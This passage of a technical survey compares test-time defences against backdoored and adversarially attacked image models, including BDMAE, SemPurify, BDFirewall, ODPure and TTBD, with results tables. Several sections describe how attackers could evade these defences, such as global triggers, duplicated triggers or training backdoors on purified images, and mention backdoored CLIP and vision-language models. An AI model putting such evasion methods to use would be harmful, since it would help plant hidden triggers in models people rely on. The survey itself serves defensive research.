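| Strong ShrinkPad | 88.3% / 54.4% | 77.2% / 58.6% |
| BDMAE | 92.9% / 91.8% | 69.5% / 73.9% |

BDMAE is clearly the best on faces. On ImageNet100 it has the best balance between the two kinds of accuracy, but blurring and ShrinkPad do less harm to clean images.

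Sun and colleagues also tested harder triggers. When each CIFAR-10 image had its own irregular coloured curves, BDMAE with the larger autoencoder classified 80.0% of triggered images correctly, about the same as strong ShrinkPad's 80.6%. With a patch of nearly invisible noise in the corner of ImageNet10 images, BDMAE reached 73.1% and weak ShrinkPad 83.3%. A faint trigger is easy to disrupt, but it is hard to find because the restored patch looks much like the original.

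### Triggers that cover the whole image

BDMAE "focuses on the most popular local triggers". Sun and colleagues suggest transforming the image first to handle global ones. Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) tested BDMAE on both kinds in *SemPurify*, a paper on a rival defence based on a diffusion model. The table gives their results for BDMAE on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Without a defence, every backdoor had an attack success rate of at least 99.6% on CIFAR-10.

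| Backdoor | Trigger | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on triggered images, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, GTSRB | Attack success, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small square | 0.66% | 86.17% | 0.30% | 1.64% |
| PhysicalBA | Small square, trained to survive changes to the image | 16.14% | 77.92% | 0.34% | 20.54% |
| Blended | Faint noise over the whole image | 30.51% | 30.11% | 17.67% | 57.03% |
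| WaNet | Slight warping of the whole image | 57.27% | 32.58% | 14.64% | 98.4% |
| Semantic Blended | Faint picture over the whole image | 97.00% | 2.80% | 98.20% | 0.68% |

(The WaNet figure for Imagenette follows from the average that the paper gives for all five backdoors.)

BDMAE's results on BadNets confirm those of Sun and colleagues. It had almost no effect on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB when the trigger was a faint picture of Hello Kitty laid over the whole image.

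The method makes this failure likely. With a global trigger, every mask leaves a quarter of the trigger visible, so the label may never change. The autoencoder also fills in masked patches using visible ones that contain the trigger, so it can reproduce the pattern. BDMAE restores at most a quarter of the patches, so at least three quarters of the trigger would remain even if the scores were perfect.

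The similarity between the original and purified images supports this explanation. The average SSIM was 0.99 for WaNet and 0.93 for BadNets, so BDMAE hardly altered WaNet's warped images. Yu and colleagues conclude that when BDMAE fails to locate the trigger, its output stays close to the input and keeps the trigger. A high SSIM is therefore not evidence that a purifier has worked.

This explanation doesn't account for how the failures vary between datasets. BDMAE removed most of the effect of warping on traffic signs but almost none of it on Imagenette. Against the faint picture on Imagenette, it lowered attack success to 0.68%, but the model classified only 42.71% of the triggered images correctly.

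Yu and colleagues also tested BDMAE on versions of CLIP with a backdoor triggered by an invisible perturbation. Attack success fell from 98.3% to 35.6% on Caltech101 and from 99.3% to 49.3% on OxfordPets. Clean accuracy fell by about six and nine percentage points, respectively.

*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) adapts BDMAE as a baseline for models that answer in text. These models can't use the full method, so the baseline keeps only the image score. Because that score alone did poorly on ImageNet100, the baseline probably understates BDMAE's performance.

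### Attackers who choose the trigger

Sun and colleagues report no test with a trigger designed to defeat BDMAE. An attacker has little need for one, since two older attacks, Blended and WaNet, already defeat BDMAE on some datasets.

ShrinkPad has a similar problem. The paper that introduced it also introduced PhysicalBA, which trains the backdoor on transformed images so that the backdoor survives changes like those ShrinkPad makes. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, ShrinkPad lowered attack success on CIFAR-10 to 2.85% for BadNets but only to 91.14% for PhysicalBA. BDMAE lowered PhysicalBA's success to 16.14%, presumably because it replaces the trigger instead of moving it.

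An attacker could also add several copies of a local trigger, each able to activate the backdoor on its own. A mask would then have to hide all of them to change the label. This would weaken BDMAE's label score but not its image score, which doesn't depend on the label.

Such copies might be a greater problem for TRIM, a newer black-box method that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) describe in *Beyond Small Patches*. TRIM uses a segmentation model to divide the image into regions that follow visible outlines, which should fit an irregular trigger better than a fixed grid. It replaces one region at a time, flags any whose replacement changes the label, and then fills in all the flagged regions together. If an image contains two triggers and either is enough to produce the attacker's label, replacing one leaves the label unchanged, so TRIM flags neither. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge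 a related case, in which a dominant trigger conceals a weaker one. They keep a record of known triggers so that TRIM can recognise the dominant one in later images and concentrate on the rest.

TRIM's lowest attack success rate was 1.16%, and the tests included blended triggers. However, TRIM skips regions above a certain size because they are more likely to be the main object or the background. It may therefore miss a trigger that covers the whole image, unless the segmentation model divides the image into small regions. *ODPure* (2026) similarly argues that methods that locate and repair a trigger suit visible patches but may fail on subtle global patterns.

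### Masked autoencoders against adversarial examples

An adversarial perturbation usually covers the whole image, so a defender can't cut it out. A masked autoencoder can still help because the perturbation makes the image harder to reconstruct. *AMRM-Pure* offers an explanation. The autoencoder normally fills in a hidden patch by giving most weight to similar visible patches. When a hole in a roll of tape was hidden, for example, it relied mainly on another hole and the surrounding patches. After an attack, it gave high weight to distant patches with different shapes and colours.

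*Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder* (Tsai, Chao and colleagues, 2023) uses this effect in a defence called DRAM. DRAM measures the autoencoder's reconstruction error on the hidden patches and compares the errors on incoming images with those on clean ones. The comparison uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

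At a false-positive rate of 20%, DRAM detected 82% of AutoAttack images on ImageNet and 91% of images from PGD with a budget of 8/255. At the same false-positive rate, it detected only 57% to 59% of images from two attacks that limit the total size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. If 100 of 10,000 images came from AutoAttack, DRAM would catch about 82 of them and also flag 1,980 clean images.

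The repair step looks for a small change r that makes the image easier to reconstruct:

minimise ‖(1 − v) · (x + r − G(v · (x + r)))‖₂ over all r with ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the incoming image, G is the autoencoder, and v is a mask with 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones. The defender solves this with PGD and sends the changed image to the unchanged classifier. Mao and colleagues' defence works the same way but uses a contrastive loss.

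DRAM raised the robust accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 under AutoAttack from 0.1% to 22.4%, compared with 3.3% for repair with a contrastive loss. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it raised robust accuracy from 16.1% to 24.8%. These attacks targeted only the classifier.

Tsai and colleagues also tried an attack that takes account of the autoencoder. The attacker maximises

L_class − λ · L_rec

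where L_class is the classifier's loss and L_rec is the reconstruction error. As λ rose from 0 to 6, the attack became less effective against the classifier, and Tsai and colleagues concluded that attackers find it hard to fool both networks at once. But this attack doesn't include the repair step. It only asks for an image that looks normal to begin with, and it was at its strongest with λ at 0, when it was an ordinary attack on the classifier. By the standards of Croce and colleagues, an adaptive attack weaker than a generic one is a sign of a poor attack.

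*AMRM-Pure* gives a better idea of how much robustness remains under attack. Its simplest version repairs images in nearly the same way as DRAM, and its developers attacked the full procedure with exact gradients. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 40.53% and clean accuracy was 88.57%. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 24.75% and clean accuracy was 67.53%. Under BPDA, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.89%, so BPDA greatly overestimates the robustness of this kind of purifier too.

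With the same larger classifier on CIFAR-10, the masked autoencoder scored 42.21% and DiffPure scored 42.20%. In the same paper, adversarially trained networks scored between 60% and 64% under AutoAttack. The best version of *AMRM-Pure* reached 62.13% under the exact-gradient attack, but it replaces the plain autoencoder with a masked diffusion model and trains it further with labelled images. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) also modifies the plain autoencoder, by adding a training loss that rewards the removal of perturbations.

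Karami, Nemati and colleagues (2025) use a masked autoencoder only as a detector in *MedFedPure*, a defence for hospitals that train a shared model without exchanging patients' scans. The autoencoder learns from clean scans. At test time, the defender ranks scans by reconstruction error, and a diffusion model cleans those with the largest errors before classification.

They report 87.33% robust accuracy on brain scans under a seven-step PGD attack with a budget of about 4/255, compared with 49.50% for pFedDef, a rival method that uses adversarial training. Because pFedDef is itself a defence, the difference doesn't measure what the detector and purifier add to an undefended model. Clean accuracy was 97.67%, against 98.33% for pFedDef.

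The detector flags a fixed share of the images, 18% for brain scans and 5% for CIFAR-10. If half the scans were adversarial, the purifier could clean at most 36% of the adversarial ones, so the classifier must have labelled at least 51% of them correctly without purification. The same calculation gives at least 68% on CIFAR-10, where pFedDef scored 14.28% in total. The classifier may therefore account for most of the gain. Alternatively, the cut-off may have been set using clean images, in which case the detector could flag more of the adversarial ones.

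The robust accuracy for another CIFAR-10 test is 69.13% in the text but 51.43% in the table. Karami and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

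## Removing backdoor triggers with diffusion models

BDMAE replaces only the patches it flags as suspicious, so it often fails to remove a trigger that covers the whole image. Other purifiers degrade the entire image to destroy any trigger, then restore the lost detail with a diffusion model. Most of these don't need labels from the suspect model, so they require no extra queries. However, they can also alter clean images.

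### Why DiffPure leaves visible triggers behind

Nie and colleagues built DiffPure to defeat adversarial examples. It adds noise to an image and then removes it. Sun and colleagues tested DiffPure on backdoored classifiers with small visible triggers. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, it lowered attack success from 99.0% to 16.2% or 15.6%, depending on how the noise was removed. BDMAE lowered attack success to below 1%.

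A visible trigger changes pixel values much more than an adversarial perturbation does. In the earlier example, DiffPure's noise was about five times as large as the perturbation. On the same scale of −1 to 1, a white trigger on a black background changes a pixel by 2. DiffPure only reduces this change to 1.90, which is six times the noise's standard deviation of 0.316.

Enlarging the image makes the trigger even easier to recover. Sun and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 256 pixels across to fit the diffusion model, which turned a 2 × 2 trigger into a block of 256 pixels. The noise averaged over that block has a standard deviation of only 0.02. The noisy image is therefore good evidence that the original contained a white square, and the diffusion model restores one.

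*BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage defence. The last stage adds a little noise to the image and removes it with 20 diffusion steps. On CIFAR-10, this stage alone lowered attack success from 89.7% to 1.4% for the WaNet backdoor, whose trigger is a warping of the image. When the trigger was a small grid pasted into the image, attack success stayed at 95.0%.

Adding more noise does not solve the problem. At the strength Sun and colleagues used, DiffPure already changed facial expressions and features, which matter for recognising a person, and sometimes failed to restore the digits on traffic signs.

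### ZIP: blurring before restoration

*Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced ZIP, which degrades the image with a linear transformation such as a blur. A pretrained diffusion model then fills in the missing detail, guided by the degraded image. The defender does not have to train the diffusion model for the task (hence "zero-shot") or have access to the classifier's internals (hence "black-box").

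A blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, so its effect depends on the trigger's texture. If a trigger brightens one pixel by 200 levels, a 5 × 5 blur spreads this into a change of 8 levels over 25 pixels. The same blur reduces the contrast in a 9 × 9 block of random pixels to about a fifth. But the centre of a solid white 9 × 9 square stays white, because all the pixels in its average are white. A faint picture with large, smooth shapes also survives.

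ZIP blurs images at a fixed strength, although the defender does not know which trigger to expect. *ODPure* criticises this choice because any one strength may be too weak to remove some triggers and too strong to preserve the details the model needs.

### SemPurify: restoration guided by tags and features

Yu and colleagues designed SemPurify to preserve more of the content by giving the diffusion model a description of the image. The defence has three steps:

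1. The Recognize Anything Model (RAM), a public image-tagging model, extracts numerical features S_e and a list of tags S_t from the image.
2. A blur or another linear transformation turns the image x into x⁺.
3. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, generates a restored image. The blurred image guides its layout, the tags act as a text prompt, and the features supply finer visual information.

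The developers of the restoration network trained it to predict the noise ε in a noisy, compressed image z_t:

minimise the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, x⁺, S_e, S_t)‖²

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction and t sets the amount of noise. This training changed only the parts that feed in the guidance and kept the main image generator fixed. Yu and colleagues used the trained network from an existing system for sharpening low-resolution photographs, without training it further.

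The method assumes that a trigger has little effect on RAM. In one example, a small trigger made the classifier label a photograph of a church as "dog". RAM still produced tags such as "church", "tower" and "spire". The trigger added the tags "daylight" and "lead to", but nothing related to dogs. The assumption is plausible because the attacker planted the backdoor in the classifier, and RAM never learned to associate the trigger with dogs.

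### Results on five backdoors

Yu and colleagues tested SemPurify on a ResNet-34 classifier with the five backdoors from their BDMAE comparison. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, attack success rate and accuracy on triggered images, in that order, as percentages averaged over all five backdoors.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDMAE | 88.27 / 40.32 / 45.92 | 97.34 / 26.23 / 65.74 | 80.66 / 35.66 / 44.79 |
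| ZIP | 75.66 / 2.73 / 71.71 | 81.30 / 6.77 / 75.29 | 81.25 / 6.61 / 78.79 |
| DataElixir | 88.57 / 1.32 / 68.94 | 94.83 / 13.62 / 34.34 | 86.25 / 34.37 / 55.73 |
| SampDetox | 78.13 / 0.90 / 74.45 | 51.94 / 5.27 / 46.98 | 85.65 / 29.44 / 59.05 |
| SemPurify | 86.29 / 1.19 / 85.00 | 90.81 / 2.35 / 85.76 | 83.71 / 3.18 / 82.57 |

SemPurify has the highest accuracy on triggered images for all three datasets. It improves on ZIP mainly by preserving content better, since ZIP also removes most triggers. On CIFAR-10, the two differ by 1.5 points in attack success but by 13.3 points in accuracy on triggered images.

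On average, SemPurify lowers accuracy on clean images by about three points on CIFAR-10, two on Imagenette and seven on traffic signs. For the traffic-sign classifier with the warping backdoor, clean accuracy falls from 98.1% to 81.6%. If every error counts equally, the averages imply that SemPurify improves overall accuracy on traffic signs only when at least about 8% of inputs carry a trigger, compared with about 4% on the other two datasets.

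The comparison puts DataElixir at a disadvantage. *DataElixir* (2023) introduced the method to clean a poisoned training set before training a new model on it, but Yu and colleagues applied it only to test images and kept the backdoored model. DataElixir purifies only the images it identifies as poisoned, which keeps clean accuracy high but leaves any triggers it misses intact. When the trigger was faint noise over Imagenette images, the attack still succeeded 96.7% of the time.

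SampDetox, from 2024, adds weak noise everywhere and stronger noise where a visible trigger seems likely. It too left the attack success rate at 97.7% on Imagenette when the trigger was faint noise.

### What the tags and features contribute

Yu and colleagues also ran SemPurify on Imagenette with only one kind of guidance. Each pair of figures gives the attack success rate, then accuracy on triggered images.

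| Trigger | Features only | Tags only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 1.07% / 83.36% | 0.16% / 69.22% | 0.99% / 83.18% |
| Faint noise | 0.31% / 81.98% | 0.02% / 70.77% | 0.28% / 82.64% |
| Faint picture | 6.96% / 72.58% | 0.31% / 60.22% | 6.11% / 77.65% |
| Warping | 1.80% / 82.70% | 0.39% / 65.37% | 1.55% / 76.91% |

Most of the benefit comes from the features. Adding tags clearly helps only against the faint cartoon elephant trigger, where it raises accuracy by five points. For warping, accuracy with both kinds of guidance is reported as 82.34% in the main results but 76.91% elsewhere, so the tags either make no difference or do harm, depending on which figure is correct.

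Attack success is lowest with tags alone. One possible reason is that RAM computes the features before the blur, so they may carry traces of the trigger into the restored image. Tags are just a list of words and can carry much less. But images restored from tags alone also lose more of their real content, and this loss may destroy the trigger.

### Backdoored CLIP, image sharpening and running time

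All the diffusion purifiers worked well on the backdoored versions of CLIP that BDMAE only partly protected. On Caltech101, SemPurify lowered attack success from 98.3% to 0.2%, and ZIP to 1.1%. On OxfordPets, SemPurify lowered it from 99.3% to 3.2%, compared with 5.7% for ZIP, 6.3% for DataElixir and 4.1% for SampDetox. With SemPurify, CLIP's accuracy on triggered images was 91.3% on Caltech101 and 93.3% on OxfordPets.

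The Caltech101 test provides little evidence about the value of a diffusion model, because ShrinkPad lowered attack success to 0.9% without one. On OxfordPets, attack success was still 47.9% with ShrinkPad.

Yu and colleagues also tested a backdoored image-sharpening network whose trigger makes it output a picture of a black bug. SemPurify reduced the similarity (SSIM) between the output and this picture from 0.86 to 0.20. It also made the network worse at sharpening clean images, reducing the similarity between the output and the correct sharp image from 0.89 to 0.78.

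On an A100 processor, SemPurify took 0.51 seconds per Imagenette image, compared with 0.21 for BDMAE, 1.04 for ZIP, 12.2 for SampDetox and 15.3 for DataElixir. It also needed about 5.8 gigabytes of memory, more than three times as much as any of the others, because of its large text-to-image model.

### Conflicting results for ZIP and SampDetox

Li and colleagues tested ZIP and SampDetox too, and found them much weaker. The table compares attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

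| Purifier | Trigger | Yu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP | Small pasted pattern | 0.90% | 81.10% |
| ZIP | Faint Hello Kitty picture | 1.23% | 29.30% |
| SampDetox | Small pasted pattern | 1.04% | 14.12% |
| SampDetox | Faint Hello Kitty picture | 1.19% | 54.34% |

The triggers differed. Yu and colleagues used a random 2 × 2 pattern and gave the picture a weight of 10%, while Li and colleagues used a 3 × 3 grid and a weight of 20%. The classifiers also differed, and Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images instead of 5%. These differences may explain the gap. If they do, a slightly larger or stronger trigger would be enough to defeat ZIP. Li and colleagues do describe ZIP as effective only against small triggers.

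Even the order of the running times is reversed. Li and colleagues measured 7.49 seconds per image for ZIP and 0.40 for SampDetox. ZIP is much faster per image on batches because its software can combine 64 small images into one large one. A batch of 64 took 39.7 seconds.

Each group compared these purifiers with its own new method, which performed best. Another group therefore needs to check SemPurify's low attack success rates, preferably with larger triggers.

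### BDFirewall: a separate step for each kind of trigger

Li and colleagues argue that no single treatment suits every trigger. BDFirewall applies three in turn:

1. One network looks for pasted patterns that do not fit their surroundings, and another fills in the gaps.
2. A third network estimates any faint pattern blended into the whole image, and the defender subtracts it. This network learned to treat the photograph as noise and the trigger as the signal.
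3. The light diffusion step removes triggers that are almost invisible.

The order of the steps matters because diffusion smooths the sharp edges that reveal a pasted pattern. When Li and colleagues ran the diffusion step first, the attack success rate for the pasted grid rose from 2.4% to at least 25%.

With BDFirewall, eleven existing attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded between 0.9% and 4.4% of the time, and accuracy on triggered images was between 74.7% and 90.7%. BDFirewall took 0.12 seconds per image and never queried the classifier, but the defender has to train BDFirewall's networks on clean images similar to those the classifier will receive. The main CIFAR-10 results come from networks trained on CIFAR-10. When Li and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-100 instead, accuracy fell by an average of 5.3 points on clean images and 4.9 points on triggered images.

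SemPurify needs no clean images from the task, but it relies on other people's data and models. Yu and colleagues state that the tagging model must be trustworthy, and the same applies to the image generator. An attacker who tampered with either could add misleading content to the restored image.

The test images must also resemble these models' training data. A tag such as "sign" does not distinguish one speed limit from another, which may be why SemPurify loses the most clean accuracy on traffic signs.

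### Triggers that survive as part of the picture

All these methods assume that the restoration step will remove the trigger and keep the rest of the image. *BadToken* (2025) provides evidence against this assumption. It describes a backdoor that changes particular words in the answers of language models that accept images. In one example, a backdoored model described two dogs as two cats. ZIP weakened the attack but did not eliminate it. The purified images still contained recognisable triggers, especially when the trigger was a pasted patch.

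A trigger that depicts a real object could be harder still for SemPurify to remove. One of the stickers that Gu and colleagues put on stop signs was a flower. RAM might correctly tag it as a flower, and that tag could lead the text-to-image model to restore it.

In the extreme case, the trigger is an ordinary property of the object. Li and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes the model misclassify green cars, and BDFirewall failed to stop it. A purifier that preserves content should keep a green car green, so better restoration would not help. Li and colleagues consider the threat limited because the attacker can't add such a trigger to an arbitrary image.

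### ODPure and attackers who know the defence

ODPure protects object detectors, which mark each object in an image with a box and a label. A backdoor can make a detector mislabel objects, miss them or report objects that are not there. The defender makes 45 degraded versions of the image, using 15 types of corruption at three strengths, and restores each with a diffusion model. The defender then runs the detector on all 45 restored images and groups the boxes with the same label and nearly the same position. A group normally needs about ten boxes to count as an object, and the defender keeps the box with the highest confidence score from each group that counts.

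The vote works if a trigger survives in only a few versions. Suppose a trigger creates a false object and survives in each version independently. If its chance of surviving in each version is 10%, the false object appears in at least ten versions about 1% of the time. If the chance is 30%, this happens about 90% of the time.

On COCO, a large dataset of everyday scenes, one backdoor made the YOLO object detector mislabel objects. ODPure lowered the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 1.5% and raised mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, from 0.4% to 52.0%. ZIP lowered the success rate to 2.8%, but mean average precision was only 30.6%. ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a moving car.

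Its developers also considered an attacker who knows the defence and chooses a trigger to evade it. A plain white patch has no texture for the corruptions to disrupt, and a Poké Ball sticker looks like an object that the diffusion model might restore. The table covers two detectors, two datasets and all three types of attack, so each trigger's average is over twelve results.

| Trigger | Average attack success, no defence | Average with ODPure | Range with ODPure |
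|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard (standard) | 89.6% | 10.9% | 0.0% to 28.0% |
| Poké Ball | 91.9% | 24.6% | 6.7% to 46.0% |
| White patch | 84.5% | 51.7% | 24.4% to 72.6% |

The white patch was smaller than the chessboard in most of the tests and the same size in the rest. *ODPure* reports in its main text a reduction of over 60% in attack success for solid colours, but the largest reduction in its detailed results is 56%, from 86.6% to 38.5%.

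This attacker only picked a simple trigger. A more determined one could pass triggered images through the purifier before adding them to the training set, so that the model learns to respond to whatever remains of the trigger. PhysicalBA does something similar by training on transformed images, although it does not use SemPurify's transformations. On Imagenette, its attack success rate against SemPurify was 7.33%, the highest of the five backdoors.

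The attacks in the main SemPurify and BDFirewall experiments all predate the defences and were not designed to evade them. Yu and colleagues also used random patterns for their pasted triggers, and blurring easily disrupts such patterns. A solid white square would be a simple first test of SemPurify. The next test could be a backdoor trained on SemPurify's own output, which an attacker could generate because its tagging model and image generator are public.

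## TTBD: repairing a backdoored model from unlabelled test inputs

Guan and colleagues' test-time backdoor defense (TTBD) uses the attacker's inputs to remove the backdoor from the model, whereas input purifiers leave it there and have to clean every image. An attacker has to present the trigger to exploit the backdoor, and triggered images activate the neurons that carry the backdoor. TTBD looks for triggered images in a batch, identifies the neurons that make the attack succeed, and prunes (removes) them. The defender needs access to the network's internals but no labels, clean images or further training.

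Before deployment, a defender usually has only clean images and has to guess which neurons carry the backdoor. Fine-Pruning, an early method, removes neurons that clean images rarely activate. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) removes those most sensitive to artificial disturbances. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) says that the ideal way to identify backdoor neurons is to compare each neuron's activation on triggered and clean images. It reports that methods using only clean data find only some of the neurons for which this difference is large. After deployment, the defender may have triggered images too, but they arrive mixed with clean ones.

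### Finding the triggered images

The first stage of TTBD is called Detection During Pruning (DDP). The defender goes through the batch one image at a time:

1. Prune the neurons that respond most strongly to this image, but spare those that matter most to predictions across the whole batch. Stop early if the network's accuracy falls too far.
2. Run the pruned network on every image in the batch and count how many predictions change.
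3. Restore the network and move on to the next image.

Guan, Liang and He, in *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing*, the final version of their paper, define the prediction change score as

PCS = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ŷ'ᵢ ≠ ŷᵢ]

where n is the number of images, ŷᵢ is the original prediction for image i, ŷ'ᵢ is the pruned network's prediction, and the bracket counts 1 if they differ. The defender treats the six images with the highest scores as triggered.

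Suppose a batch of 100 images contains ten with the trigger, and pruning always changes the predictions for five clean images. If pruning guided by a triggered image disables the backdoor, the ten triggered predictions change as well, and the score is 0.15, compared with 0.05 when a clean image guides the pruning. With only one triggered image in the batch, the scores would be 0.06 and 0.05, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DDP therefore works best when a batch contains several images that activate the same backdoor.

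TTBD can also use an existing detector called TeCo. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced TeCo for models that return only a label. The defender applies 15 types of corruption to an image, each at five increasing levels. For each type, the defender records the lowest level at which the label changes, or 6 if it never does. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers.

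A clean image's label tends to change at similar levels across corruptions. A trigger may stop working under slight blurring but survive a large change in brightness. For example, if a clean image's label changes at level 3 for five corruptions, level 4 for five and level 5 for five, the score is 0.82. If five corruptions disable a trigger at level 1 and the other ten never do, the score is 2.36. Scoring each image can take up to 76 predictions.

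Across seven backdoors and five datasets, TeCo gave a random triggered image a higher score than a random clean one about 94% of the time. The defender still has to choose a threshold without examples. With a fixed threshold of 1, TeCo classified about 79% of images correctly.

Guan and colleagues found TeCo no better than chance on VGG19, an older image classifier that Liu and colleagues had not tested. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) reports that TeCo is also less effective on object detectors. A newer backdoor detector, *TED++* (2025), outperformed two other recent methods on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but it needs a small validation set, which a TTBD defender may not have.

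### Choosing neurons by Shapley value

The second stage decides which neurons to prune permanently. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are neurons, and V(S) is the network's performance when only the neurons in the set S are active. The Shapley value of neuron i is

φᵢ = average of V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) over all orders of the neurons

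where S contains the neurons that come before i in a given order.

Suppose two neurons, a and b, carry a backdoor. The attack succeeds 80% of the time with a alone, 60% with b alone, 90% with both and never with neither. Each order divides the 0.9 differently:

| Order | Contribution of a | Contribution of b |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| b, then a | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.55 | 0.35 |

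Removing only neuron a lowers attack success by 0.3, and removing only neuron b lowers it by 0.1, because the remaining neuron is usually enough for the attack to succeed. A defender who tested neurons one at a time would underestimate both. The Shapley value also accounts for each neuron's effect when the other is absent.

A real network has far too many possible pruning orders to try them all. Guan and colleagues sample about 40 at random, prune neurons in each order and record each change in performance. They stop each run once performance drops below a threshold, since later changes are negligible.

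TTBD computes two values for every neuron, using the original network's predictions as labels. The first measures the neuron's effect on attack success on the detected images. The original network gives triggered images the attacker's label, so a neuron that helps preserve that label helps the attack. The second measures the neuron's effect on accuracy across the whole batch. It averages the absolute size of each change, because otherwise a neuron that raises accuracy by 0.05 in half the orders and lowers it by 0.05 in the rest would appear to have no effect.

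The defender prunes neurons that rank high for attack success and low for accuracy. The second condition limits the damage from detection errors. If one of the six detected images is actually a clean photograph of a cat, neurons that recognise cats will wrongly rank high for attack success. They should also rank high for accuracy if the batch contains other cats, so the defender will probably keep them.

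Both the detection step and the Shapley values help TTBD remove backdoors. On CIFAR-10, the full method left an average attack success rate of 2.32%. When Guan and colleagues replaced the detected images with random ones, the rate was 65.23% and clean accuracy was six points lower. When they kept the detection step but chose neurons by activation alone instead of by Shapley value, the rate was 16.37%.

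### Results from a batch of 100 images

The main experiments used 100 unlabelled images, ten of them with the trigger. The seven backdoors included small squares, faint patterns, image warping and triggers that differ from image to image. The TinyImageNet tests left out one backdoor because the researchers could not plant it successfully. Fine-Pruning and ANP had access to 5% of the clean training data. PreAct-ResNet18 is a common image classifier. Each pair of figures gives average clean accuracy, then average attack success.

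| Defence | CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, VGG19 | TinyImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.31% / 88.18% | 89.88% / 85.40% | 54.31% / 99.01% |
| Fine-Pruning | 92.51% / 66.09% | 89.91% / 83.11% | 50.90% / 87.04% |
| ANP | 87.82% / 12.65% | Not applicable | 50.33% / 46.11% |
| TTBD with TeCo | 89.35% / 1.55% | 87.45% / 65.59% | 50.96% / 2.12% |
| TTBD with DDP | 89.67% / 2.32% | 87.57% / 2.64% | 50.12% / 2.11% |

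TTBD nearly eliminated the attacks on both networks when it used DDP for detection. When it used TeCo instead, attack success on VGG19 stayed above 80% for five of the seven backdoors, so the repair depends heavily on the detector.

The batch can be fairly small. On VGG19, attack success was 2.62% with 50 images, five of which had the trigger, and 2.06% with 200. With 100 images, it was 2.79% when 5% had the trigger and 1.74% when 20% did.

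On TinyImageNet, TTBD with DDP lowered clean accuracy from 57.75% to 47.63% for a backdoor that uses a different trigger for each image, a large loss that the average accuracy obscures. Guan and colleagues attribute the greater losses on this dataset to the network having fewer spare neurons, and suggest that fine-tuning on clean images would recover the accuracy. They do not report accuracy on triggered images.

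Comparisons of clean accuracy also need care. Fine-Pruning appears to improve the CIFAR-10 model slightly. *TARE* (2026) examines similar gains in other papers and finds that a widely used benchmark's backdoored models were not fully trained for two of the attacks, including image warping. A defence that fine-tunes such a model can finish its training and so appear not to reduce clean accuracy. This may also have affected the comparison here, since Guan and colleagues took their settings from a public benchmark. TTBD does no training, so it would not benefit. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) adds that high overall clean accuracy does not mean a repair has preserved the model's normal performance. A repair could, for instance, lose most of its accuracy in a single class.

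### When few inputs carry the trigger

An attacker can make detection harder by using the trigger rarely. Guan and colleagues tested this by putting a trigger on 1% of the images and leaving some batches entirely clean. The defender pooled 20 batches, or about 2,000 images, 20 of which had the trigger, and combined TeCo with DDP. On the PreAct-ResNet18, average attack success fell to 5.70%, but clean accuracy also fell, to 84.50%.

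If triggers stay that rare, the repair would cause more errors than it prevents. Among 10,000 later inputs, 100 of them with triggers, the repaired model would misclassify about 770 more clean images and prevent at most 82 successful attacks. If every error counts equally, the repair reduces total errors only when more than about 9% of inputs carry a trigger. For the main CIFAR-10 result, this threshold is about 3%.

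The repair may also come too late. If the model classifies each image as it arrives, about 18 of those 20 triggered images will already have received the attacker's label. An operator could withhold all labels until the batch is complete, but this wouldn't work in a driverless car, which has to react immediately. TTBD is therefore more useful against an attacker who needs the backdoor repeatedly than against one who needs it once.

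The model may also have no backdoor. DDP selects the six highest-scoring images whether or not any contains a trigger, so the defender could prune useful neurons from a clean model. Li and colleagues, whose defence corrects shifts in a network's activations, argue that a defender should establish that a model has a backdoor before repairing it, but TTBD has no such step. Requiring a minimum score for detected images might help, though the defender would have no clean examples for choosing that minimum.

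### Attackers who expect a repair

None of the seven backdoors in the TTBD experiments was designed to resist TTBD. An attacker who controls training could aim at either stage.

Liu and colleagues tried this against TeCo by adding a term to the backdoor's training loss that makes the model respond to corruption the same way with and without the trigger. With an invisible trigger on CIFAR-10, TeCo's chance of ranking a triggered image above a clean one fell from 87% to 59%, while attack success fell only from 97.2% to 91.7%. They conclude that evading TeCo weakens the attack, and for a small visible trigger it did, with attack success falling to 30%. Evasion also worked less well on CIFAR-100 and on traffic signs, where TeCo still ranked the images correctly 91% of the time. But an attacker who can choose the trigger and test the model before releasing it needs only one combination of trigger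 and dataset that works.

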